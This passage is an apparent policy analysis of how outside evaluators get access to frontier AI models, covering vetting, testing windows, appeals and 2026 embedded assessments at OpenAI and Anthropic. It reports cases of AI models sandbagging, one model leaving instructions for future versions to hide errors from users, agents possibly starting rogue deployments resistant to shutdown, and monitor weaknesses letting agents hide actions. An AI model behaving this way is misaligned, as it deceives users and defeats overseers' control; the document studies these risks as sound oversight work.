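Only staging by question would allow the request in the last row, which may be the safest way for a new team to learn white-box methods on a closed model. The older model can do less damage if misused, though some of its design secrets may also apply to its successor.

Combining the three criteria would avoid the worst of these results. The model's risk could set the minimum access that the developer must offer at least one evaluator, the question being studied could determine the permissions, and the team's record could determine how closely the developer supervises it. A new group might then read activations on the developer's premises, while an established one did the same work remotely.

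### Who checks the evaluator

Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. The developer and the evaluator would share responsibility for the assessment, but the developer alone would approve access on a need-to-know basis. The developer knows best which secrets a test might expose, but it also has an interest in choosing a lenient tester.

Brundage and colleagues would move much of the checking of evaluators to an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for specialties. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. A team could then use one certificate with several developers, which would save a small group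 from repeating the same checks. But if the nonprofit wrote its requirements with large firms in mind, small groups might never get the certificate.

The Commission chooses its own experts. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the draft made an open selection procedure the standard route. The Commission could also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's rules on service contracts and grants. In every case it would have to check that the expert had suitable information security.

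Under the draft, the Commission also had to consider an expert's links with AI companies over the previous 12 months, including shared ownership, staff, resources and contracts. The Future of Life Institute considers this weak. The EU's medicines agency checks for industry employment in the past three years, and its food safety agency requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

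The institute accepts that few people can do this work, so it proposes looser rules at first. Until 2 August 2028, experts could join directly from an AI company if they gave up their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. A tie between 12 and 36 months old would count only if it was with the company under evaluation, and even then it might not disqualify the expert.

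Rules like these work against staging access by track record. A team earns a developer's trust by working with it repeatedly, but the Commission could then treat those recent contracts as a reason to doubt the team's independence. The institute would extend the list to research funding and computing access arrangements. A university group that accepted free computing time from a developer might then become ineligible to test models for the Commission.

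### How long access lasts

Evaluators have had much less time than the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

In one to three weeks, a team can run its existing tests and find obvious faults. Charnock and colleagues say a team usually can't design new methods, build tools for the particular model or repeat tests that failed in that time. This matters more for unusual models, because existing tests are less likely to suit them.

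It is harder to tell whether access windows have grown longer since then. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, says it discloses how long it had access for each assessment, but its statement of principles gives no lengths. The Commission's draft also set no duration for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute wants longer access periods for models with systemic risk, and extensions when the experts say they need them.

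Longer testing windows require more testers as well as more patience from developers. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models over two years, or about 520 weekdays. If the institute had tested one model at a time, each would have had about 17 weekdays. Even a government body would have to test some models in parallel to give each one 20.

A longer window also makes it more likely that the developer will change the model before release. An evaluator could split the time, for example by spending 15 days on an early checkpoint and the last five repeating its most important tests on the version due for release.

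Model access, information and time don't have to increase together. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about revealing its training methods could offer deeper access to the model instead of documents. This flexibility helps when the evaluator's question is narrow. But it also lets a company offer whatever is easiest for it to provide and describe the result as deep access.

Evaluators should nearly always get more time when they get more model access. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days, although AL2 adds fine-tuning. If one round of fine-tuning and retesting takes five days, a team that spends half of the 20 days on ordinary tests has time for only two rounds, and it needs one of those as a control.

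### Keeping the tested version

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the version they tested even after the developer replaces it. Other teams could then repeat the test, and developers would find it harder to report only their best runs.

Storing an old version of a model costs little, but running it can be expensive. At the rental price used earlier, keeping a trillion-parameter model running all year would cost about $420,000. Loading it for one week every quarter would cost about $32,000, and researchers who want to repeat a published test can usually wait for the next scheduled week.

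Some results also need updating. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, and that major releases and serious incidents should trigger new reviews. A scheme could support this by disabling an evaluator's login after a test, without revoking its approval, and restoring the login when the developer changes the model.

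### Refusals and appeals

An evaluator that doesn't get the access it needs can say so publicly. After testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025, METR wrote that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. SecureBio promises to say in its public report if it considers its access insufficient. Readers then know not to rely too heavily on the result, but they find out only after the test, and the developer may respond by not inviting the evaluator back.

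A proper appeal needs someone to hear it before the test. A separate team inside the developer could decide quickly and see all the relevant secrets, but it would still work for the company. An accreditation body would be more independent, but its reviewers would have to sign confidentiality agreements. A regulator could force the developer to comply, but would probably be the slowest.

The Commission's draft let businesses that build on another company's model, and have complained about that company, comment before the Commission closes a case. It gave evaluators no such role. The Future of Life Institute wants independent researchers and civil society groups to be able to submit evidence too. If they could, an evaluator could report being refused access, but the Commission wouldn't have to reverse the refusal.

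An appeals reviewer could limit appeals to whether the team's question needs the requested access and whether the team can protect what it receives. They could settle both without seeing the model's internals. The deadline has to be short, because an appeal that lasts 20 business days would use up an entire standard testing window.

### What ends access

Most access should end on a date set in advance. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, contract terms that require data destruction, and searches for evaluation accounts no longer in use. Renewing access then requires someone to decide that the evaluator still needs it.

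Misconduct or a conflict of interest can end an evaluator's access early. The Future of Life Institute wants the Commission to dismiss any expert who hides a material conflict of interest. An expert who discovers a possible conflict would have to report it at once and stop work until the Commission decides. The institute would also bar experts from taking jobs with AI developers for 12 months, so that nobody writes a favourable report in the hope of being hired.

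Evaluators can also lose access for reasons outside their control. When Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in 2026, it stopped a whole category of testing rather than one team's account. Developers need to be able to do this quickly, but they could also use a pause to get rid of a critic, so a scheme should distinguish suspension from removal. A developer could suspend access immediately for a limited period, but would have to give a reason for removing an evaluator permanently, and the evaluator could appeal.

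### How a small university group could move up

Suppose five people at a university want to know whether a new closed model still contains dangerous biology knowledge that its developer tried to suppress. They are two machine-learning engineers, a statistician, a biologist and a manager who handles security and contracts. The figures below are invented, except for the prices and sizes used earlier.

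To start, the group needs only a customer account. It sends the model 300 four-option multiple-choice questions, which costs about $4 at the prices used earlier. The model gets 26% right. Guessing would give 25%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the group can't distinguish the model's score from chance. The group now has a working question set and the software to run it, but it doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is failing to show it.

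The group then applies for fine-tuning access. It has to show three things:

- Prompting can't answer its question. The score of 26% is its evidence.
- It can do the work. The engineers take an open-weight model, suppress a harmless subject and recover it with about a hundred training examples, and another team repeats the experiment from their published code.
- It can protect the material. Named staff use hardware security keys, and the biologist keeps the sensitive questions on a separate computer.

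The second condition helps newcomers most, because the group can meet it without any developer's permission.

In return, the developer gives the group 20 business days of fine-tuning access to an isolated copy, with log-probabilities and a list of the subjects that safety training covered. The engineers train one version on biology examples and a control version on unrelated text. The biology examples cover different facts from the test questions, so the model can't learn the answers from them. The biology version scores 60% and the control 27%. The standard error of this 33-point difference is about 3.8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

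The group can now distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge, which it couldn't do through the API. It also has a set of training examples and a control procedure that it can try on other models.

But the result doesn't explain why the original model answered badly. It might have recognised the test and held back. To investigate, the group asks for activations. This time it has to demonstrate a probe on an open-weight model and explain why fine-tuning can't answer the question. The demonstration should include situations that weren't in the probe's training examples, where the lie detectors did much worse. The group also declares its funding and limits its request to one layer and 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each.

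At the sizes used earlier, those activations take up 60 GB. The developer lets the group read them under supervision on the company's machines for 30 business days. The group trains its probe there and takes away only the probe and its scores.

The group can now check whether a probe built from different examples also detects the signs of test awareness that the developer reports. It still can't show that awareness caused the low score. To do that, it would have to change the activations and see whether the answers improved, which requires permission to alter the model's internals and carries more risk.

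The developer might refuse the third request because the group has never handled such sensitive material. The group could then work under an established evaluator that has. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has, and these arrangements would also give a new team supervised experience.

Delay is a bigger obstacle. If each of the two reviews takes ten business days, the fine-tuning 20 and the work on activations 30, the sequence lasts 70 business days, or 14 weeks. OpenAI launched a flagship model in September 2026 and a newer version in November, so the group would probably still have been working on the first when the second came out. The developer could avoid this by vetting the group between releases and letting the approval carry over to later models, so that the group would need approval only for each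 new question.

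## What access have evaluators been given inside the companies?

During 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, where they saw unreleased models, raw chains of thought and training records that customers never get. The companies still decided which models the evaluators could test and how long they could stay, and usually kept the right to remove confidential material from what the evaluators published.

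### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that, since GPT-4, it had supported independent tests of early checkpoints before deployment. For GPT-5, these covered autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing on this schedule was a poor basis for managing the risks of AI, because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The schedule works better for products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer.

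The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, is the clearest example of how testing can come too late. Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Internal use can also reveal faults that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. Earlier tests often couldn't have found such problems because, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes, many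 treated models like chatbots.

Evaluators can also learn little from the finished model about what its training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint can at best find out whether the model still does this. If the evaluator also has the training transcripts and reward scores, they can find out when the model started doing it and whether it scored higher when it did.

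Apollo concludes that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Its examples make a good case for studying training and internal use, but a company could in principle send records of both to an outside team or put them in an enclave. The main advantage of being inside is being able to find out which records exist and ask an engineer what they mean. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

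Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. It argues that outsiders can still specialise in detecting scheming and spread the cost of that expertise over several developers. An outsider can also read secret material and publish only a conclusion, which should be more credible than the developer's own assurance. However, readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

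### The engagements so far

The table lists the main engagements of 2026. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining model behaviour. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts named below.

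| Engagement | People | Length | Material | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | – | 16 February to 16 March | Best internal models; raw chains of thought; private information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Companies approve private facts, but not the report | – |
| METR and Redwood test OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation; some technical staff | Broad summary; OpenAI can redact, and the evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions | – |
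| METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days over three visits | Transcripts of the agents' work | Full report, with OpenAI's redactions | – |
| Faculty at Anthropic | – | – | Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's; details unsettled | Unsettled | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints; code; training data and results; approved staff | Two reports, with OpenAI's redactions | – |
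| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks from early December | A few models; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers compute |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with OpenAI's redactions | – |
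| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Internals of models during training | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most companies. METR examined whether AI agents used inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. METR gave each company a private report, asked which confidential facts it could use, and then wrote a public report that didn't need the companies' approval.

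METR also drew on a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. According to Wiblin, one person spent three weeks inside the company imagining he was an evil version of Claude and looking for a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

The most direct example of what evaluators gain from inside access is testing a company's internal monitoring, which customers can't reach. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses at OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

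The Hugging Face inquiry, which began as a two-day visit, shows how little investigators can do in a short stay. Three people spent six days on it, or 18 person-days at most, while Apollo's six people could put in about 500 person-days over four months if they work full-time. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Greenblatt was criticising his own team's methods.

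Anthropic's choice of Faculty raises a different problem, a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that it runs a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent company, which the two announced in December 2025. Faculty may do careful work, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own way.

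### What OpenAI's four pilots cover

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each evaluator gets a selection of these based on what it is assessing.

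Apollo's pilot has the most explicit structure. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
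4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving visible reasoning, a search of its transcripts may miss its attempts. The second claim is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. The first needs evidence from training, so Apollo will get reinforcement learning results with the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints, which might show when a behaviour appeared.

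METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader project, a survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

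Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception and manipulation. A fault in one of these tests could affect how OpenAI judges many models, so even a short review may be valuable. The review will start in early December and run through the year-end holidays, when fewer employees are likely to be available to answer questions.

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. Its researchers will use the company's software to study model internals during training, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This could make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent check in the same sense as Apollo's or Transluce's reports.

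### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI and the evaluator agree in writing on the scope, access, resources and safety arrangements before work begins. The evaluator then knows what to expect, but it has to settle these terms before knowing what it will find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial remedy. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how they affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce never asked a question or OpenAI prevented it from answering.

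Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it might look bad. An outsider would find it hard to check that promise. If OpenAI withholds a dataset for security reasons, for example, Apollo may not know enough about its contents to tell whether the reason is genuine.

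OpenAI also controls the working environment. It reviews each member of Transluce's embedded team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it supplies their devices, infrastructure and workspace. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. In the summer's monitoring exercise, both evaluators had an escort, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. Such rules protect secrets well, but an escort can make employees less willing to speak openly.

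Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem without management finding out.

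Apollo can't publish what approved employees tell it either, unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two days of a training run. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check the claim and publish the finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't disclose that the engineer said the monitor was off.

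Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark shouldn't appear in a report as established fact. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over the testimony it has most reason to dislike. Apollo could reduce that problem by reporting how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI refused, and which of the four claims each refusal affected.

Transluce first raises disputes over access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is better than relying on the manager who made the original decision, but the final decision still stays within OpenAI's governance. A six-week pilot also leaves little time to appeal.

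Companies also want to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would prevent an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A cooling-off period would also keep the evaluator off rivals' projects for a set time after the engagement ends. If Apollo's six people had to wait three months after a four-month pilot, for example, other developers couldn't use them for seven months. A large consulting firm could easily replace them, but a small evaluator might not be able to. A central part of Apollo's case for outside assessment is that an evaluator can spread its expertise over several developers.

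OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has editorial control of its report on similar terms, and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

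A more important restriction in Transluce's agreement is that the team can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Evaluators wanted to work inside companies largely because models can be dangerous before release, but the public won't see Transluce's findings on those models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. By contrast, METR was able to publish an overall judgement about internal agents at four companies in its earlier report.

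### Who controls what gets published

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised more in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

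The same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access inside the companies and be protected from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty would struggle to meet that condition because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic.

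In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. That reply confirms part of Reuters' account, since a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. It leaves unclear whether Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm.

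OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring exercise that summer didn't follow that practice. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Both expected more transparency in future, and OpenAI later gave Apollo and Transluce better terms.

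The harder disagreement is over what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's rules for rewarding its models during training are an obvious example. A rival could copy them, but they are the best evidence for or against Apollo's first claim, that training didn't encourage subversion.

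*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out when publication could cause harm. The company could still correct errors and supply evidence. The public version would always include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would work well for exploit details, where the reviewer only has to judge the danger, but trade secrets would be harder because the reviewer would also have to estimate their commercial value.

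Evaluators may hold back even when the company has no veto. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

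METR was similarly frank about its report on the four companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. Each of these choices is reasonable, but together they make the report more favourable to the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, and METR's account gives some idea of how that affects a report even when no one censors it.

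### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

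Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks, but they haven't finalised the details.

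"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since OpenAI employees presumably can't all see everything. In October, METR proposed a more useful standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. A researcher investigating misalignment at OpenAI could normally search internal messages and talk to colleagues in person. By that measure, the November pilots clearly fall short, though they provide more access than outside evaluators usually had before.

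The difference matters most for faults outside the written scope. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Evidence of a broken commitment is more likely to be in a message about a deadline than in a model checkpoint. Still, thezvi thinks the evaluators are good choices and the investigations valuable. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but calls the collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

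### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified.

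The former employees say OpenAI is backing away from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

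These accounts deserve weight because the three former employees worked with evaluators and saw some of the negotiations. But they also have a dispute with OpenAI, and their criticism of the pilots doesn't show whether they broke confidentiality rules. A company has to be able to discipline staff who share secrets without permission. OpenAI could be right about the dismissals and still have broken its promise about access.

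Whatever the truth, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Employees on the approved list now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outsiders, and they may say as little as possible. Companies could help by writing clear rules on what approved employees can discuss and promising not to discipline anyone for answering an evaluator's question honestly. The open letter asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, and the employees who talk to them need similar protection.

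### What a report must disclose

Access by itself doesn't give a reader evidence of safety. A report that finds no fault is reassuring only if the evaluators would probably have found one and would have been able to publish it. Let p be the chance, in the reader's view, that a company has a serious fault of the kind under study. Let d be the chance that the evaluators find the fault if it exists, and s the chance that a fault they find stays out of the public report. If evaluators never report a fault that isn't there, then:

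P(fault | clean report) = p(1 − d(1 − s)) / [p(1 − d(1 − s)) + (1 − p)]

The table uses invented figures and assumes that the reader starts by putting the chance of a fault at 20%.

| Assessment | d | s | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow access, free publication | 0.3 | 0 | 15% |
| Deep access, free publication | 0.9 | 0 | 2% |
| Deep access, half of discovered faults suppressed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% |

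When evaluators get deeper access but can't publish freely, most of the benefit is lost, and readers learn little more than they would from a shallow test reported without restrictions. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets evaluators at least tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions.

A report therefore has to help readers estimate both d and s. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluations, lists six kinds of context that a report should give. The scope, methods and available resources mainly help readers estimate d, while the auditor's identity, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review mainly help them estimate s. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, says that evaluators disclose different things because their interests differ, and it proposes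 common principles so that readers can compare results.

For d, readers need to know not only what access the evaluators had but also how much of the available material they examined and how reliable their methods were. When AI agents do much of the reading, as in the Hugging Face inquiry, it would help to know how many of the agents' findings the researchers checked by hand and how many of those were wrong. The researchers should also check a sample of transcripts in which the agents found nothing, because checking the findings can't show what the agents missed.

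Evaluators could estimate d directly by testing their methods on models with known faults, as researchers do in auditing games. A post published by Redwood Research argues that it is unclear how well such results carry over to real models. It also argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim, partly because a model might recognise the tests or deliberately underperform. So d will usually be a rough estimate, and a report that gives only a confident conclusion hides that uncertainty.

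METR's report on the four companies gives unusual detail about what it may omit. METR explains that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report. METR also says that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it removed some interesting supporting details without marking each one. A future report could fix the first problem by naming every participant before anyone has seen a result.

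Transluce's plan meets more of these requirements. It will publish its access requests and OpenAI's decisions, and it will document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. But for a model that OpenAI uses only internally, s is 1, because Transluce can't publish any fault it finds. Under the formula, the reader's estimate then stays at 20%, however thorough the work was, and only those who see the unredacted report will know whether it should change.

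## How do incentives to build one's own capacity change with the level?

Deeper access makes an evaluator's own skills more valuable, but it also makes spending money on them riskier. Anyone can read a model's answers, while a team that has never trained a probe can do little with a file of activations. But a developer can decline to renew white-box access after a single test, whereas an API account usually lasts as long as the customer pays. A team thinking of hiring an interpretability specialist has to weigh how much the specialist would add against the risk of losing the access they need.

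### Why a team needs skills before it gets access

Companies that try to learn from outside research face a similar problem. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the underlying concepts.

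Brief exposure isn't enough to build capacity. Cohen and Levinthal cite research suggesting that if learners stop practicing one kind of problem before they master it, little carries over to the next kind. An evaluator with one week of access to activations could easily finish its report without learning a method it can use again.

They also doubt that a firm can gain the ability simply by hiring people or paying consultants. Newcomers take time to become useful, and much of what they need to know about a firm is unwritten. An evaluator can hire a developer's former engineer who knows how training records are organised, but the rest of the team still needs enough background to understand what the engineer tells them. Confidentiality agreements also limit what embedded evaluators can tell colleagues, so they could learn a great deal inside a company while their own organisation learns very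 little.

Waiting also risks what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. The firm doesn't notice which developments matter, and every later step takes more investment because the firm missed the earlier ones. Similarly, a team that puts off learning white-box methods until a developer offers white-box access may not know which layers to ask for, or be able to show that its question needs them.

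In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research adds most to its ability to learn when outside knowledge is hard to absorb, and adds nothing when anyone can use that knowledge without special expertise. This suggests that a team has more to gain from building skills at the white-box level than at the API level. But the model describes firms that profit from what they learn. An evaluator's new skills may mostly benefit the public, in which case the evaluator pays for the learning but gets little of the return.

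### What access adds and what it can take away

Access gives a team practice on the models that matter most and a reason to write reusable software. A published evaluation of a frontier model also shows funders and other developers that the team can do the work, but the team needs permission to publish. Transluce, for example, can't add anything it finds in OpenAI's internal-only models to its public record.

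But the easiest way to use access often leaves a team with little testing capacity of its own. Suppose two teams each get 20 days with a model. One writes its own test software, with a small component that connects to the developer's system. The other uses the developer's tools, starts sooner, runs more tests and probably writes the better report. If the developer then changes its system, or another company gives both teams access, the first team has to rewrite only that component, while the second has to start again.

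The second team's choice is sensible when the deadline is tight, as it often is. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and cut back its plans to fit, but then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A team with so little time will use whatever works immediately. It could build its own tools between releases, but it would need money that isn't tied to a particular test.

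### When tools of one's own pay for themselves

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether access continues. Suppose a team's tools cost F, and each engagement with a developer brings in m towards that cost after paying for everything else. The first engagement is certain. After each one, the developer renews access with probability q, and if it doesn't, access ends for good. The expected number of engagements is then:

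1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

On average, the team recovers the cost of its tools if m / (1 − q) is greater than F, or equivalently if q is greater than 1 − m/F. If F is $1.2 million and m is $300,000 (both invented figures), the team needs four engagements to recover its money, so q must exceed 0.75. If the same tools work for three developers on equal terms, each round brings in up to $900,000, and q only has to exceed 0.25.

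Two changes to the assumptions show how sensitive the result is:

| Situation | Chance of renewal needed |
|---|---|
| One developer | 75% |
| One developer, with a 20% chance before each new engagement that the tools have become obsolete | 94% |
| Three developers, same tools | 25% |
| Three developers, with $200,000 of extra work to adapt the tools to each of the second and third | 44% |

The calculation ignores interest and assumes that renewal doesn't depend on what the team found. It also uses only averages, which hides a serious problem for small organisations. A team with one developer and a 75% chance of renewal breaks even on average, but it reaches a fourth engagement only if the developer renews three times in a row. The probability of that is 0.75³, or 42%, and the team loses money the other 58% of the time. A large consulting firm can take that gamble many times, but a nonprofit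 that can afford to take it only once may reasonably decide not to.

### Once the money is spent

So far, the developer has either renewed access on the same terms or ended it, but it can also offer worse terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side pays for something that is useful mainly in a single relationship, and the other side can then demand a better deal because the money is already spent.

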